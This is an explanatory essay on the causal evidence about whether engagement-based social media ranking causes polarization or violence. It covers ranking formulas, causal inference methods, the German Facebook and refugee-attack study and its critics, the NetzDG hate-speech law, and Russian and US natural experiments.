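# Do social media ranking algorithms cause violence or polarization? The causal evidence and its lessons for auditing AI agents

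## Ranking algorithms and what would count as causal evidence

Most people have more posts waiting in their Facebook feed than they could browse in one session, according to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, and the same is true of other large social media platforms, such as YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). Each platform therefore uses a ranking algorithm, which is software that scores posts, usually by predicting how the user will react, and uses the scores to select and order what the user sees. The main aim is to increase engagement, meaning measured use of the platform, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent.

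Critics hold that ranking for engagement spreads hatred, drives political camps apart and has contributed to killings. The companies dispute this, and researchers disagree about how much of it the evidence supports. The question also matters legally because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights. The Act lists the design of recommender systems among the factors in those risks (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). Assessing such a risk requires separating the effects of ranking from what would have happened anyway. Measuring harm from AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, poses the same problem.

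### How ranking works

To build a ranked feed, a platform gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each, combines each post's predictions into one score, and sorts the posts by score.

The pool of candidate posts differs by platform. Facebook's main system collects posts from a user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, and leaves out posts flagged for breaking the company's rules, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. In the version of its code that X released in 2023, each request for a feed assembled roughly 1,500 candidates, about half of them from accounts the user did not follow, according to Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*.

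A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the user will react to each candidate post in each of several ways. X (2026) lists fifteen reactions in the description of its code, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, muting the author and reporting the post. The model bases its estimates mostly on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. These estimates are poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, though the same models are much better at predicting which posts will be popular with large numbers of people.

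The third step is plain arithmetic. The platform multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. The software then sorts the candidates by score and makes adjustments, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. Position matters a good deal because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

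Suppose two posts are candidates for one user's feed. The first gives a library's new opening hours, and the second accuses a political party of betraying the country.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library hours | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Angry accusation | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

A like counts 1 throughout. When a comment also counts 1, the library post ranks first. When a comment counts 10, the accusation scores 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.58 and ranks above it. The accusation moves ahead once a comment counts more than three times as much as a like. The formula counts furious and grateful comments the same, and this change in ranking can happen even if nobody at the company prefers anger.

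X also gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so a higher chance of these actions lowers a post's score. If the user had a 1% chance of reporting the accusation, and a report counted −30, the accusation's score would fall from 0.58 to 0.28, just below the library post's.

Real weights have been as lopsided as the invented ones. In Twitter's 2023 formula a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, and in August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply to 5.0. The weights alone do not show how much each reaction affects the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's code, points out that they multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of reactions, so a rare action needs a large weight to matter at all. When Li and Gao put the 2026 weights into a simulation of the 2023 system, the order of posts hardly changed (the rank correlation between the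 old and new orders was 0.995). Angry posts also do not always draw comments. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, posts with angry or disgusted language drew slightly more retweets relative to replies than other posts did. The example therefore shows how ranking could favour anger, but researchers have to measure whether it does so on a given platform.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared each user's ranked "For You" feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. Users also engaged more with content they disagreed with, which would explain the result. The comparison does not establish how seeing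 these posts affected users.

The usual alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first instead of ranking them by predicted reaction. Twitter's feed worked much like this until 2016. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. Users still choose whom to follow, and followed accounts can repost things, so a post can go viral without a ranking algorithm. If the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, switching to a chronological feed changes both the order of the posts and the pool they come from.

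Ranking algorithms also change over time, so a study of ranking covers one version, at one time, on one platform. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after misleading thumbnails filled the site. Facebook reweighted its formula in 2018 to favour interactions between people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often adjust their weights.

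### What a causal effect is

Suppose the towns in a country that use a platform heavily suffer an average of six violent attacks a year. The platform's causal effect on those towns is six minus the average number of attacks they would have suffered in the same year without it. Nobody can observe that second number, because the towns did have the platform, so all the methods in this field estimate it from other data.

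The tempting substitute is to look at towns that hardly use the platform. Say they average two attacks. The difference is four, and a headline writer would attribute four attacks to the platform. But heavy-use towns may also be bigger and younger, with a longer history of street fighting, and might have had five attacks with no platform at all. The observed difference then splits into two parts:

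6 − 2 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 2)

The first bracket is the causal effect, one attack. The second is the gap that would have existed anyway, three attacks. A simple comparison gives only their sum, four, so it cannot separate the two. More data of the same sort does not help, because comparing a million towns would still give a difference of four. Researchers can adjust for characteristics such as population, age and income, but only if someone has measured them.

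Violence may also increase platform use, because people check their phones during a riot to find out what is happening. Where more people carry phones, more violence gets filmed and reported, so a count based on news stories rises even if violence does not. Bias can also hide an effect. If a platform spread first in peaceful, prosperous places, heavy use would coincide with little violence even if the platform were increasing violence.

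### Randomization, natural experiments and instruments

Randomization removes the second bracket, except for chance differences. Suppose researchers take 2,000 users, randomly assign 1,000 to a chronological feed, and leave the rest on the ranked one. The two groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and standard formulas give the likely size of that difference. Any larger gap that appears later comes from the feed.

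People do not always keep the feed they are assigned. If 400 of the 1,000 people assigned to the chronological feed go back to the ranked one, dropping them from the analysis would reintroduce selection bias, because they probably differ from the people who stayed. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. If the chronological feed makes the 600 who keep it two points warmer toward the opposing party and does nothing for the other 400, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. Dividing by 0.6 recovers the two points, provided that the assignment itself had no effect on the people who switched back. The 1.2 points are an estimate of the effect of offering the feed to everyone, while the two points are an estimate of the effect of using it on those who keep it.

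Even a well-run trial can miss part of an effect if one person's treatment affects another person's outcome (interference) or if the effect remains after its cause is removed (persistence).

Researchers can't assign half a country to live without the internet, so studies of violence rely on natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes exposure roughly as chance would. Suppose a telephone company lays a fast cable up one of two similar valleys because the ground there is easier to dig. If attacks in the two valleys had risen and fallen together for years but diverged after the cable arrived, the cable is a plausible cause. This inference depends heavily on exposure being close to random, so someone has to argue that the company's reasons had nothing to do with violence, and readers may not accept that argument.

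A researcher interested in one platform might also use the cable as an instrument, which is a source of variation that shifts exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. If 50% of people use the platform in the valley with the cable and 20% in the other, and there are 2.6 attacks per 100,000 people in the first valley and 2.0 in the second, then the cable raised use by 30 percentage points and attacks by 0.6 per 100,000 people. Going from nobody using the platform to everybody using it would therefore add 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 attacks per 100,000 people.

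That calculation assumes that the cable affected violence only through the platform. But the cable also brought news sites, private messaging and perhaps jobs. If any of these affected violence, 0.6 is still a sound estimate of the cable's effect, but the figure of 2 for the platform is wrong. No test on the same data can fully settle whether any of them did.

### Four treatments, three kinds of outcome

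Researchers have varied at least four things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from people using a study of one as evidence about another.

Internet access is the broadest treatment. It brings social media, but also search engines, foreign news, banking and a way to organize crowds. Platform use is narrower, and researchers can vary it for individuals through a deactivation experiment, a randomized trial in which they pay some users to stop using a platform for a set time. Someone who stops using Facebook loses the ranking, but also friends' news, groups and messages, and gains free time. Removing ranking is narrower still. People stay on the platform, and only the way their feed is built changes, usually to chronological order. The narrowest treatment changes only the ranking objective, for example from rewarding comments to rewarding what users say they want to see.

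These treatments can have different effects, even opposite ones. Internet access could increase violence by helping crowds organise, even if ranking had no effect. Ranking could make people more hostile while internet access as a whole calms a region by bringing jobs. A comparison of ranked and chronological feeds could show no difference even though a ranking algorithm with a better objective would improve on both.

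Outcomes fall into three kinds: exposure to content, attitudes, and violent acts. Seeing hostile posts may lead people to hate, and hatred may lead them to attack someone, but each step needs its own evidence. Violence could also rise without any change in attitudes, for example if a post giving the time and place of a march brought together people who were already hostile.

"Polarization" can mean at least two things. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own. Surveys often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50, which can widen if they come to like the other party less or their own party more. Issue polarization is the distance between political sides in their opinions on policy. If one party's voters average 3 on a seven-point scale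 about taxes and the other party's average 5, the distance is 2. Either kind of polarization can change without the other. For example, opposing voters may come to detest each other while their views on taxes stay the same.

Neither is the same as support for violence, which researchers measure by asking survey respondents whether force against opponents is ever justified. A person can rate the other party at zero and still think it wrong to hit anyone. Support for violence also differs from violence itself, which researchers count from police files, court records or news reports. Whether someone who supports violence commits an assault also depends on opportunity, companions, weapons and fear of arrest.

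Pairing each treatment with each outcome gives a grid of twelve questions. Every study in the following sections addresses one of these questions, and some address more than one.

| What varies | Exposure to content | Attitudes | Violent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Do newly connected people meet more hostile material? | Do their political views or feelings change? | Do attacks rise where the network arrives, or fall when it goes down? |
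| Use of a platform | What do people stop seeing when they leave? | Do those who leave feel differently about opponents? | Do places with more users, for reasons close to chance, see more attacks? |
| Ranking versus no ranking | Does the ranked feed hold more hostile posts than the chronological one? | Does the ranked feed make people like opponents less? | Does the ranked feed lead to more violence than the chronological one? |
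| One ranking objective versus another | Does a different formula show fewer hostile posts? | Does it change how people feel about opponents? | Does it change the amount of violence? |

For example, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) belongs in the third row because it compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with those in a chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed expressed more hostility toward the political out-group, by 0.24 standard deviations (s.d.), a result that belongs under exposure. A standard deviation measures spread, and expressing effects in this unit lets readers compare them across different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 s.d. moves a case from the middle to about the 59th percentile. The ranked posts also made readers feel worse about the out-group, by 0.17 s.d., and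 better about their own side, by 0.08 s.d. These results belong under attitudes, although a reaction to particular tweets is a weaker effect than a lasting change of feeling. A third feed, sorted by what users said they wanted, contained less hostility than the engagement feed, so the study also belongs in the fourth row, but it has no results for the last column.

Most studies that measure violence vary internet access or platform use, and most studies that vary ranking measure exposure or attitudes. The two lower cells of the last column, which would hold evidence that ranking algorithms cause violence, are nearly empty.

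Part of the reason is that violence is too rare to measure reliably in a trial of individual users. Suppose that one user in 10,000 commits a politically motivated attack in a given year, which would be a very high rate for a country at peace. In a trial that followed 20,000 people for a year, half with ranking and half without, we would expect one attacker in each group. If ranking doubled the risk, we would expect two attackers in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To see enough violence, researchers have to study whole towns, regions or countries. At that scale, they can compare places where cables, outages or government orders have changed who is online, but a change to the ranking formula usually reaches every town at about the same time, so there are no unaffected towns to compare.

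## Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

More than a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and a wave of attacks on them followed. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) asked whether Facebook had increased the number of attacks. They hypothesized that anti-refugee posts could push some people who were already hostile to refugees into attacking them, but did not claim that Facebook had created the hatred.

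In one case that fits, a trainee firefighter tried to set fire to a refugee centre in Altena, a town in western Germany. His phone showed heavy Facebook use and exposure to anti-refugee posts, according to Deutsche Welle's *A new study suggest that Facebook fuels hate crimes* (2018). A single case can't show whether he would have done the same without Facebook, so the two economists looked for a pattern across the country.

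### The data and the proxies

The violence data come from two German organizations, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, which logged 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds of them (2,226) involved damage to refugee homes. The rest were 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations, 225 arson attacks and 11 suspected cases. Nearly half of the entries come from the federal government's answers to questions from a left-wing party, and the others from police reports and the news. Müller and Schwarz assigned every incident to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks, which gives 495,726 municipality-weeks. The average is 0.007 attacks per municipality-week, or one attack per municipality in nearly three years.

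Exposure was harder to measure because Facebook did not publish how many people used it in each town, and German surveys of Facebook use gave no figures more local than the 16 federal states. As a proxy, the study used activity on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees and had more Facebook followers than any other German party. It identified 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the page, of whom 39,632 had made their home town public. A municipality's exposure was measured as the number of these users per resident.

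The weekly number of posts on the same page containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee) served as a measure of how heated the national mood was. It averaged 84 and ranged from 2 to 259. Unlike the established parties, the AfD let anyone post on its page, and it had no stated rules against racist comments.

People who use a far-right party's page differ from other people in more than their Facebook habits, so "Fanning the Flames of Hate" also uses a second proxy, based on a nonpolitical page. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that he and Müller chose Nutella Germany, the page of a chocolate-hazelnut spread, because people from all over the country engaged with it. The page provided a sample of 21,915 users with a known home town.

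### What the regression compares

The regression compares how much attacks rise between calm and heated weeks in places with many AfD page users and in places with few. Suppose there are 100 towns of each kind, with these attacks:

| | Calm week (20 refugee posts) | Heated week (140 refugee posts) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 towns with few page users | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 towns with many page users | 2 | 5 | 3 |

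Towns with many page users have more attacks even in the calm week, perhaps because they have more extremists. The regression gives each municipality its own baseline, which removes that permanent gap. The heated week is also worse everywhere, perhaps because of something in the news, and a separate baseline for each week removes the shared rise of 1. What remains is the extra rise in the towns with many page users, 3 − 1 = 2 attacks. As an equation:

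attacks per refugee = β × (page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + controls × refugee posts + municipality effect + week effect

The coefficient β measures the extra rise. In the May 2019 draft it is 0.369, with posts counted in units of 10,000. The draft illustrates its size with Bochum and Hannover, two cities one standard deviation apart in page users. It compares weeks one standard deviation above and below the average number of posts, a gap of about 123 posts. The extra rise is 0.369 × 123 × 2.86 ÷ 10,000 = 0.013, where 2.86 is the gap in page users between the two cities. The average attack rate on the same scale is 0.038, so the extra rise in the city with more page users is about 35% of the average.

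The estimate changed little when the regression also allowed the response to heated weeks to vary with neo-Nazi voting, newspaper sales or the age of the population, with each group of characteristics added separately. With all 29 controls, it fell to 0.285, or about 26% of the average. Voting for the AfD did not predict any extra rise in attacks after controlling for the number of page users. The link was stronger where page users were more active, and weaker in weeks when Germans were searching for news of Brexit, Donald Trump or the European football championship.

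These results could still occur if Facebook had no effect. Someone who comments on a far-right party's page may well be angrier than someone who only votes for the party, so the number of page users could be a better measure of local anger than any of the controls. Bad news about refugees would then set off more attacks in towns with more page users, with or without Facebook. Such reactions do happen on this timescale. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Triggers of Hate* describes research in which hate crimes against refugees jumped immediately after a crime attributed to immigrants and returned to their usual level within a few days.

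Müller and Schwarz found no significant link between attacks on refugees and posts on the AfD page about subjects other than refugees, such as Islam and the European Union. This makes general hostility to minorities a less likely explanation. News about refugees remains a possible explanation, because it leads people to post about refugees.

### What the outages add

Outages can help separate the effect of Facebook from that of local anger. When people cannot get onto Facebook, the extra rise should shrink if Facebook contributes to it and continue if anger alone drives it.

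"Fanning the Flames of Hate" uses two kinds of outage. The first is a set of eight large Facebook failures across Germany, identified from newspaper reports and checked against a website where users report faults. These failures left the rest of the internet working, but they hit every town at once. The second is local internet outages, identified from fault reports collected by the German technology site Heise. The paper keeps only faults lasting at least a day, and then only the quarter of cases with the most faults per resident, which leaves 313 municipality-weeks. Local outages have the advantage of cutting off one place while the national mood stays the same, but they cut off the rest of the internet along with Facebook.

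Accidental internet outages are useful because their timing should be unrelated to refugees, whereas governments often order shutdowns because they expect trouble. An outage also has to reduce Facebook use, which it might not do if people switch to their phones. During local outages, people in the affected municipalities posted and commented less on the AfD page, so phones did not fully replace the lost use.

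In the 2019 draft, attacks were about 40% lower than average in weeks with a national Facebook outage, and about 70% lower in municipalities with a local internet outage. The extra rise almost disappeared during Facebook outages. Its coefficient was 0.398 in normal weeks, and an outage lowered it by 0.327. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 0.69 to an increase of 0.04, though the result became slightly stronger with all the controls included.

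The result for local outages is stranger, because an outage lowered the coefficient by 2.037, more than five times its normal value of 0.369. If an outage only removed Facebook's contribution, the coefficient could not fall below zero. Taken literally, the estimate means that during an outage, towns with many page users have relatively fewer attacks when anti-refugee posting rises nationally. The paper's explanation is that a local outage cuts people off from social media completely, which would account for a fall to zero but hardly for a reversal. A likelier reason is scarce data, because when there are few events, an estimate often has to be exaggerated to reach statistical significance.

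### How many attacks the outages could have prevented

The draft's own summary table shows how scarce the data are. There were 313 municipality-weeks of local outage, and the average municipality-week had 0.007 attacks:

313 × 0.007 ≈ 2.2

At the average rate, we would expect about 2.2 attacks during all the local outages combined. A 70% reduction means that fewer than one took place. But even if the outages prevented nothing, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no attacks and a 35% chance of seeing at most one, assuming attacks happen independently of one another. So in a simple count, outages that had no effect could easily look like outages that prevented most attacks.

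The regression divides attacks by the number of refugees and compares each municipality with its own past. It gives an effect of −0.026 with a standard error of 0.008, but a rough check suggests the estimate is less precise than that. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1.006, so the average of 313 municipality-weeks picked at random would have a standard error of 1.006 ÷ √313, or about 0.057. That is seven times the reported standard error and twice the size of the effect. The gap probably arises because the usual formula estimates uncertainty largely from how much outcomes vary within the outage weeks, and they hardly vary when nearly all of them are zero.

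The paper's placebo test is a better guide because it is subject to the same shortage of attacks. The test picks 313 municipality-weeks at random, treats them as outages, and reruns the regression, repeating this 500 times. The real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the fake sets, measured by the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. This is respectable but not overwhelming evidence. Real outages may also cluster when one provider fails, which randomly scattered fake outages do not reproduce. A looser definition of an outage, covering more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, gave similar results, but even in that larger sample the expected number of attacks is only about eight.

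The national outages have the opposite problem, because Germany had about 30 attacks a week but few weeks with an outage. The draft's text counts eight outages, while the average in its summary table implies nine outage weeks out of 111. Anything else that made those eight or nine weeks calm would look like an effect of the outages. For instance, attacks peaked after the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. If no outage fell in that period, the outage weeks would have fewer attacks on average even if Facebook had no effect. In the placebo test, about one in twenty random sets of weeks gave a result at least as strong as the real outages did.

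*Fanning the Flames of Hate* describes the outage result differently in successive versions. The abstract of the first draft said that the effect "decreases with internet outages". By 2018, Müller and Schwarz had changed the abstract to say that outages "fully undo" the correlation, and they kept that wording in the May 2019 draft. The June 2020 abstract dropped it and said of the outages only that their timing was used to establish causality. That abstract gave more weight to a new finding, that right-wing social media posts contained narrower and more loaded content than news reports did. The abstract of the article published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021 ends with the same conclusion as the 2020 revision, that social media can help violent crime spread by spreading extreme views. The 35%, 40% and 70% figures come from the 2019 draft and should not be quoted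 as the published estimates.

### The objections of 2018

The study became famous in August 2018 through a *New York Times* article, which reported that attacks on refugees rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* pointed out that the 50% figure came from an earlier draft and that the researchers had since revised it to 35%.

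The sentence in the *Times* also described the wrong comparison. The 35% figure is based on a difference in the number of AfD page users, not in Facebook use generally, and it concerns the change between calm and heated weeks. Schwarz told Deutsche Welle that the argument was that hate crimes increase in places with many social media users when anti-refugee sentiment on social media spikes, not that those places have more hate crimes.

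The share of all attacks that Facebook accounts for is a better measure of its importance. Müller and Schwarz told the *Times* that this share was about one-tenth. *The National* reported a related estimate, that halving anti-refugee sentiment on social media would reduce violent incidents by one-eighth. The 2019 figures imply a similar effect. In a municipality with the average 3 page users per 10,000 residents, halving the average of 84 posts a week lowers the predicted attack rate by 0.369 × 42 × 3 ÷ 10,000, or about 12% of the average rate. This calculation assumes that the entire correlation is causal, which is disputed.

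Critics mocked the Nutella proxy most. In Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether "the whole result rests on assumptions about Nutella". The main estimates use the AfD page, so it does not. But the Nutella proxy is imprecise, because its 21,915 users come to fewer than five per municipality, and 1,276 municipalities have none. A town expected to have five users might have two or eight by chance.

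Chance variation of that kind usually makes an estimated effect smaller, though, because it blurs the difference between places with high and low use. It is therefore not an obvious source of a false positive. Müller and Schwarz replied that almost 22,000 home towns were a considerable improvement on the surveys, and that the Nutella and AfD pages gave very similar coefficients. That similarity matters because local extremism would be a natural explanation if only AfD page users predicted the extra rise, but it is a less natural one if Nutella page users predict it too.

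Attacks might also have prompted posts within the same week, rather than the other way around. The paper argues against this on the grounds that one municipality out of 4,466 can hardly move a national count of posts, and that the results held when the count excluded each area's own posts. This seems sound. The paper also argues that if attacks merely caused posts, an outage would reduce posts without affecting attacks, but this argument depends on how strong the outage evidence is.

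Neither reply answers the objection about common causes from Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Cowen quoted. The big spike in the data follows the Cologne assaults, which could have increased both anti-refugee activity on Facebook and attacks on refugees. The week effects account for Cologne's effect on the country as a whole but not for a stronger reaction in towns with more angry people, so the argument again depends on the outages.

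Thompson was also bothered that every robustness check confirmed the result, as was Dean Eckles, an MIT statistician cited by Techdirt. A good set of checks pushes an analysis until it fails, to show where the result stops holding. The 2019 draft does this only in part. It reports null results for posts on other topics and for incidents at demonstrations, but the paper's theory predicts no effect for most of these, so they also support it. Thompson had complained in particular that the outage results had no robustness checks. The 2019 draft has several, including the placebo outages and a rerun using only incidents from official sources, which guards against the possibility that attacks merely went unreported while the internet was down.

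Cowen also argued that internet outages by themselves had no consistent effect on violence, and that this "appears to exonerate Facebook". He seems to have misread the regression. Because it includes interactions with posts and page users, the coefficient for the outage alone describes a municipality with no page users in a week with no refugee posts, where the theory predicts no effect. The average effect of an outage in the 2019 draft is the 70% reduction.

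Cowen's last point has held up better. He suggested that racist feelings do not fade when someone loses Facebook for a few days, so if outages reduce attacks, Facebook is probably a tool for organizing them, as the telephone once was, and is not slowly making people more hateful. But a short outage is poorly suited to detecting slow persuasion, because views formed over months would persist through it and the test would understate Facebook's effect. It can detect effects that occur within days, such as those of a post that enrages someone or a message that sets a meeting place. It also cannot distinguish abandoned attacks from postponed ones unless the count includes the following weeks.

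### What an outage removes

An outage, like quitting Facebook, removes much more than the ranking, including in this case the AfD page itself. Facebook ranked users' feeds throughout the 111 weeks, so the German data include no unranked feeds for comparison, and the study does not estimate the effect of ranking.

In an interview with Deutsche Welle, Schwarz said that the algorithm is more likely to suggest similar political pages to someone who likes the AfD, which increases their exposure. This is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but the estimates would look the same if followers of the AfD's page had seen hostile posts in chronological order.

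Flückiger and Ludwig (2025), in *The Structure of Online Social Networks and Social Movements*, also used local Facebook outages as an instrument, in their case to study the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020. They found that protests were more likely to spread between US counties with closer ties on Facebook. As in Germany, the outages provide evidence about the network as a whole.

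### The hate speech law

From January 1, 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) exposed large social media companies to fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) used the law to test whether reducing online hate also reduced violence.

They first checked that the law changed what people saw. They used software that scores how offensive a text is to compare tweets about refugees from before and after the law. Toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users who had been the most toxic, relative to other users. It fell by about 5% among followers of the AfD, close to the 4% that Jiménez Durán and colleagues had reported for far-right users in an October 2023 draft. Some of the decline came from Twitter deleting posts, and some probably came from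 users censoring themselves.

To study violence, they again compared municipalities, using data on 10,080 anti-refugee incidents. They reasoned that a law against online hate should matter most where people had been seeing the most of it. After the law, municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD Facebook followers per resident had 1% fewer incidents than the trend in other municipalities would predict. The reduction was another half a percentage point larger per standard deviation where those followers also posted more on the AfD page.

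The one per cent effect is small and could have another cause. Attacks had fallen a long way from their peak in early 2016 for reasons unrelated to the law, and a slightly faster fall in far-right towns would be enough to produce a difference of that size. This explanation is less likely because attacks in towns with many and few followers had followed similar trends before the law, and because the result held after controlling for AfD voting, internet access and the number of refugees. A modest change in content would also be expected to have a modest effect. Still, similar trends before the law do not guarantee similar trends after it.

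The paper also compares Germany as a whole with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of 21 other countries that matched Germany's hate crime record before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic version. This method covers all kinds of hate crime and gives a national total, which a comparison between towns cannot. But it also attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed only in Germany around 2018.

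The most informative part of the study is about how the law might have worked. The study used the description of every incident to count how many people took part. The law's effect was twice as large on attacks by several people as on attacks by one person, as would be expected if the law had made attacks harder to organize. The study also used a long-running German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, and found no sign that social media users had become friendlier to refugees relative to non-users, even among AfD supporters.

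This favours Cowen's account, in which Facebook helps hostile people act together, over one in which it makes people hostile. It fits less well with the 2021 article's emphasis on the spread of extreme views. But the evidence on organizing is indirect. People who attack in groups may also encourage each other online without planning anything. The 2019 draft found no significant link between Facebook and incidents at demonstrations, where organizing should matter a good deal. And a survey of the general public cannot rule out a change in the views of the very few people who commit arson or assault.

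Müller and Schwarz (2025) argue in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that online hate affects behaviour as well as reflecting existing tensions, and that NetzDG disrupted the channels that turn hatred into violence. But the law required companies to delete posts, not to reorder them. If attackers mainly used the platforms to find each other and make plans, a chronological feed or a group page would have worked about as well for them as a ranked feed.

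## Natural experiments in the spread of social networks

To study whether years of using a social network change what people believe, researchers need places where more people have used it for a long time, for reasons unrelated to hatred or violence. A Facebook outage lasting a few days is too short to answer this question. Economists have found such places by looking at where networks happened to catch on first, which depended in Russia on where one student's classmates came from and in the United States on who signed up to Twitter around the time of a festival in Texas.

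### How an early lead becomes an instrument

People join a social network largely because their friends are on it, so a town that gets users early tends to have more users later. If the town got its first users by chance, that head start can serve as an instrument for later use of the network, provided that it lasts and that it affects violence only through that use.

The Russian network is VKontakte (VK), which resembles Facebook and had 55 million users in Russia in 2011, when Facebook had 6 million. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006 while studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. The early users were mostly his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives back home. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) counted the students from each of 625 cities who were in Durov's five-year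 cohort at the university.

That count alone would be a poor instrument, because cities that send many students to a leading university differ from cities that send few. The researchers therefore compared cities that had sent similar numbers in the cohorts before and after Durov's. Suppose two cities each sent 20 students in the older cohort and 20 in the younger one, but one sent 30 in Durov's cohort and the other sent 10. A lasting difference between the cities would show up in all three cohorts, so this gap is probably luck. In the data, a city with 10% more students in Durov's cohort had about 1.4% more VK users in 2011, while the sizes of the neighbouring cohorts were not clearly related to VK use.

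Twitter's equivalent was the March 2007 South by Southwest festival in Austin. Twitter let people there join by text message and showed tweets on screens in the hallways, and daily tweets tripled to about 60,000. Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, had no list of attendees, so they took the 658,240 Twitter accounts that follow the festival and picked out those opened in March 2007. Accounts opened in 2006 served as the comparison, as the neighbouring cohorts did in Russia, because they mark counties with a similar interest in the festival but no sudden burst of new users. Counties with one standard deviation more March joiners had about 15% more Twitter users in 2015, while the number of 2006 joiners made no clear difference.

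The Twitter instrument is much stronger than the VK one. Economists measure how well an instrument predicts use with an F-statistic. It is between 57 and 98 for Twitter, well above the usual safety threshold of about 37, but only 6.4 in the Russian analysis of hate crime. A weak instrument is a problem because the method divides the difference in violence by the difference in use, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. If something unrelated to VK raised hate crime by 1% in cities with 10% more students in Durov's cohort, the method would attribute that 1% to only 1.4% more VK users. The resulting estimate would be that 10% more users raise hate crime by about 7%.

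Other researchers have since used the festival to study other outcomes, including suicide rates in *Social media and suicide* (2024). Each study must assume that the festival affected its outcome only through Twitter use. This assumption has to be judged separately for each outcome, because a county trait unrelated to suicide might still affect hate crime. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2023) found in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* that the festival's effect on Twitter use was unrelated to election results before Twitter existed, which offers some reassurance for political outcomes.

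### Hate crime in places that were already hostile

Bursztyn and colleagues took their Russian crime data for 2007 to 2015 from the SOVA Center, a Moscow nonprofit that records murders, assaults and death threats motivated by hatred. They measured earlier nationalism by each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly nationalist party.

The study found no consistent effect of VK on hate crime across all cities, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on earlier support for the nationalist party Rodina. In the city where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more hate crime, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 47%. Where Rodina had done worst, there was no significant effect.

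The 21.7% figure describes an extreme case. The coefficients imply that Rodina's vote share was about 21 percentage points above average in its best city but only about 5 points below average in its worst. In a city with average support for Rodina, 10% more VK users would raise hate crime by about 0.5%, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether cities where VK later spread more widely already had more hate crime in 2004 to 2006, before the network could have had any effect. They found no such pattern, even in nationalist cities. But the records for those years are incomplete, with a few dozen victims in total compared with 291 in 2007 alone, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

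VK might also have made attacks more visible to SOVA without making them more common. That bias should be worst in small cities with few journalists, and it should grow as VK spreads. Instead, the estimates get larger when the analysis leaves out small cities, and they shrink over time. These results reasonably answer the concern, so the main remaining reason for doubt is the weakness of the instrument.

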